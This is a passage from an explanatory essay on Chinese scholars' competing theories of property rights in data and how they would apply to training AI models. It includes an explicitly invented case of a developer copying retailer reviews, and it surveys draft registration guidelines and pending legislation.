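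This answers only part of the objection. Gao leaves all other lawful interests in place, so the people behind the records may still have a say, and he relies on a suitable system of data governance to keep these interests from conflicting. Pricing is also a difficulty, because a company will pay for a licence only if using the data without one has consequences. The licence is worth little if the holder can rarely stop or charge unlicensed users, but if the holder usually can, the right begins to look like the exclusive control that Gao rejects.

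Both sides claim support from government policy. Wang Liming says the policy documents have confirmed rights in data and national legislation has failed to follow. Zhou argues that "data property" in the Data Twenty is quite different from traditional property, because the document plays down ownership and concentrates on use. The draft guidelines of 2026 fit Zhou's reading better on this point, since they allow several parties to hold the same right at once.

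### Training data

The growth of generative AI made the dispute more urgent because developers want very large amounts of other people's data. According to official figures cited in *Data as Intellectual Property* (Huang, Fan and Song, 2026), AI training and inference (running a model after training) used 199.48 exabytes of data in China in 2025, 42.9% more than the year before. This was about 0.4% of the data the country generated that year. The number of high-quality datasets rose by 61.1%, to more than 110,000.

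Gao is not known to have published anything on AI training data or on a Chinese AI law since 2023, though he may have spoken about them. His 2019 article comes closest to the subject. Training a model on material from many websites combines fragments that different organisations control, so his reasons for wanting data to circulate apply to it. But he relies on licensing, which may not work on this scale.

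In *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* ("On fair use of training data for large language models"), Li Mingxuan (2025) notes that developers get most of their training data by copying public web pages and collecting open datasets. Stronger property rights in data put both practices in legal doubt. Li thinks a market in licences fails because there are too many rights holders to negotiate with and it is too hard to trace which data a developer has used. Li would therefore apply a version of fair use, the copyright doctrine that allows some uses of a work without permission, on the grounds that society would gain and data holders would generally lose nothing in their own markets.

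The argument is strongest for the millions of small websites that no developer could contact one by one, and weaker for a large platform, which is easy to find and can set a price. Gao's one-to-many licence could also help with the smaller sites if their owners published standard terms, but somebody would still have to check whether developers followed those terms.

In *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* ("Lawful ways to use public personal data in machine learning"), Wang Wanqing (2026), who works at Gao's university, supports open use of such data in principle but sets conditions at each stage. Before collecting the data, the developer should assess whether copying it is legitimate and what effects copying may have. If copying affects another company's competitive interests, the developer should get permission through an API, an interface through which a company supplies data on its own terms.

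To protect the people in the data, the developer would later apply security measures suited to the type of personal information and watch for leaks and misuse. Once the product was on the market, the developer would also disclose its training data so that people could learn of the use and object to it. Li's proposal makes training easier because tracing is difficult, whereas Wang Wanqing would require developers to improve traceability.

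### An invented example: the retailer's reviews

Suppose customers post reviews under usernames on a retailer's website, and anyone can read them without logging in. A developer copies two million reviews to train a model that gives shopping advice, without breaking through any technical barrier or slowing down the site. This example is invented, and several of the answers below are inferences from general principles.

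Wang Liming's view gives the retailer the strongest case. It collected and organised the reviews, so it is a processor with a property right and can demand that the developer stop, unless an exception such as fair use applies. The reviewers are sources and can rely on their own earlier interests.

Other supporters of property rights might give more weight to the reviews being public. Liu treats control over access as the most important part of a data right, and the retailer had given everyone access. Ning counts publishing data as one way a controller allows others to use it. The retailer would then have to show that it had allowed people to read the reviews but not to copy them in bulk.

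Under Zhou's principle, the retailer could not forbid the training but could claim compensation for harm. The retailer might be able to prove a loss if shoppers asked the model for advice instead of visiting the site. It would have little to claim if the model had only learned how people write about shoes.

Under Gao's theory, the retailer would be a data holder, and the outcome would probably depend on what it had done with the reviews. If it had removed fake reviews, confirmed purchases and sorted the rest by product, it would have added value, and the developer would have taken that value without a licence. A retailer that had only provided a comment box would have a weaker claim. The reviewers would keep their own interests. Under the social control theory of Gao's 2018 article, most of them could not object to the use, but a review of a hearing aid contains information about the writer's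 health, so using it might still require consent.

Li would normally let the developer train on the reviews, although a shopping adviser that competed with the retailer's site could challenge the claim that training does not harm the data holder's market. Wang Wanqing would have the developer get the reviews through the retailer's API, because they help the retailer compete. Wang would also require the developer to disclose the reviews so that customers could object.

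Under the draft registration guidelines, the developer could apply to register its right to hold and use the copied reviews, because it collected public data automatically without intruding on or disrupting the site, provided it had not harmed anyone's lawful rights. It could register all three rights in a resulting data product that did not substantially replace the retailer's service. But the retailer could also have rights in the reviews, and an unresolved dispute over the data is a ground for refusing registration, so the retailer's objection might be enough to block the developer's application.

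A Chinese court would have to decide the case under other laws. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) warn in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* ("Resolving AI disputes, part 2"), a guide for companies, that large-scale copying from a public platform may be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the platform's service, disrupts competition or dishonestly free-rides on the platform's data. Training could also infringe copyright, because it involves loading and storing works on a server, which Ye and colleagues think a court may well treat as unauthorised reproduction. A customer who had written a long and original review could therefore have a claim even if the retailer had none. The Personal Information Protection Law would also apply if the usernames or the text pointed to identifiable people, though it allows some use of information that is already public.

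### National legislation

In mid-2026 China still had no national statute on property rights in data. Zhang Anyi blames the delay on disagreement among scholars and courts over what kind of right companies should have and how the law should protect it. Courts have had to decide cases without a statute. In September 2025, Chang Tsi & Partners' *A New Breakthrough* reported the country's first guiding cases on data rights, which are model decisions for other courts to consult.

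A general law on AI was also still in preparation. In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and vice president of the university where Gao took his doctorate, called in the party's legal newspaper for progress on such a law, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). By June 2026 the government had committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with a draft, as *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation", 2026) notes in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*.
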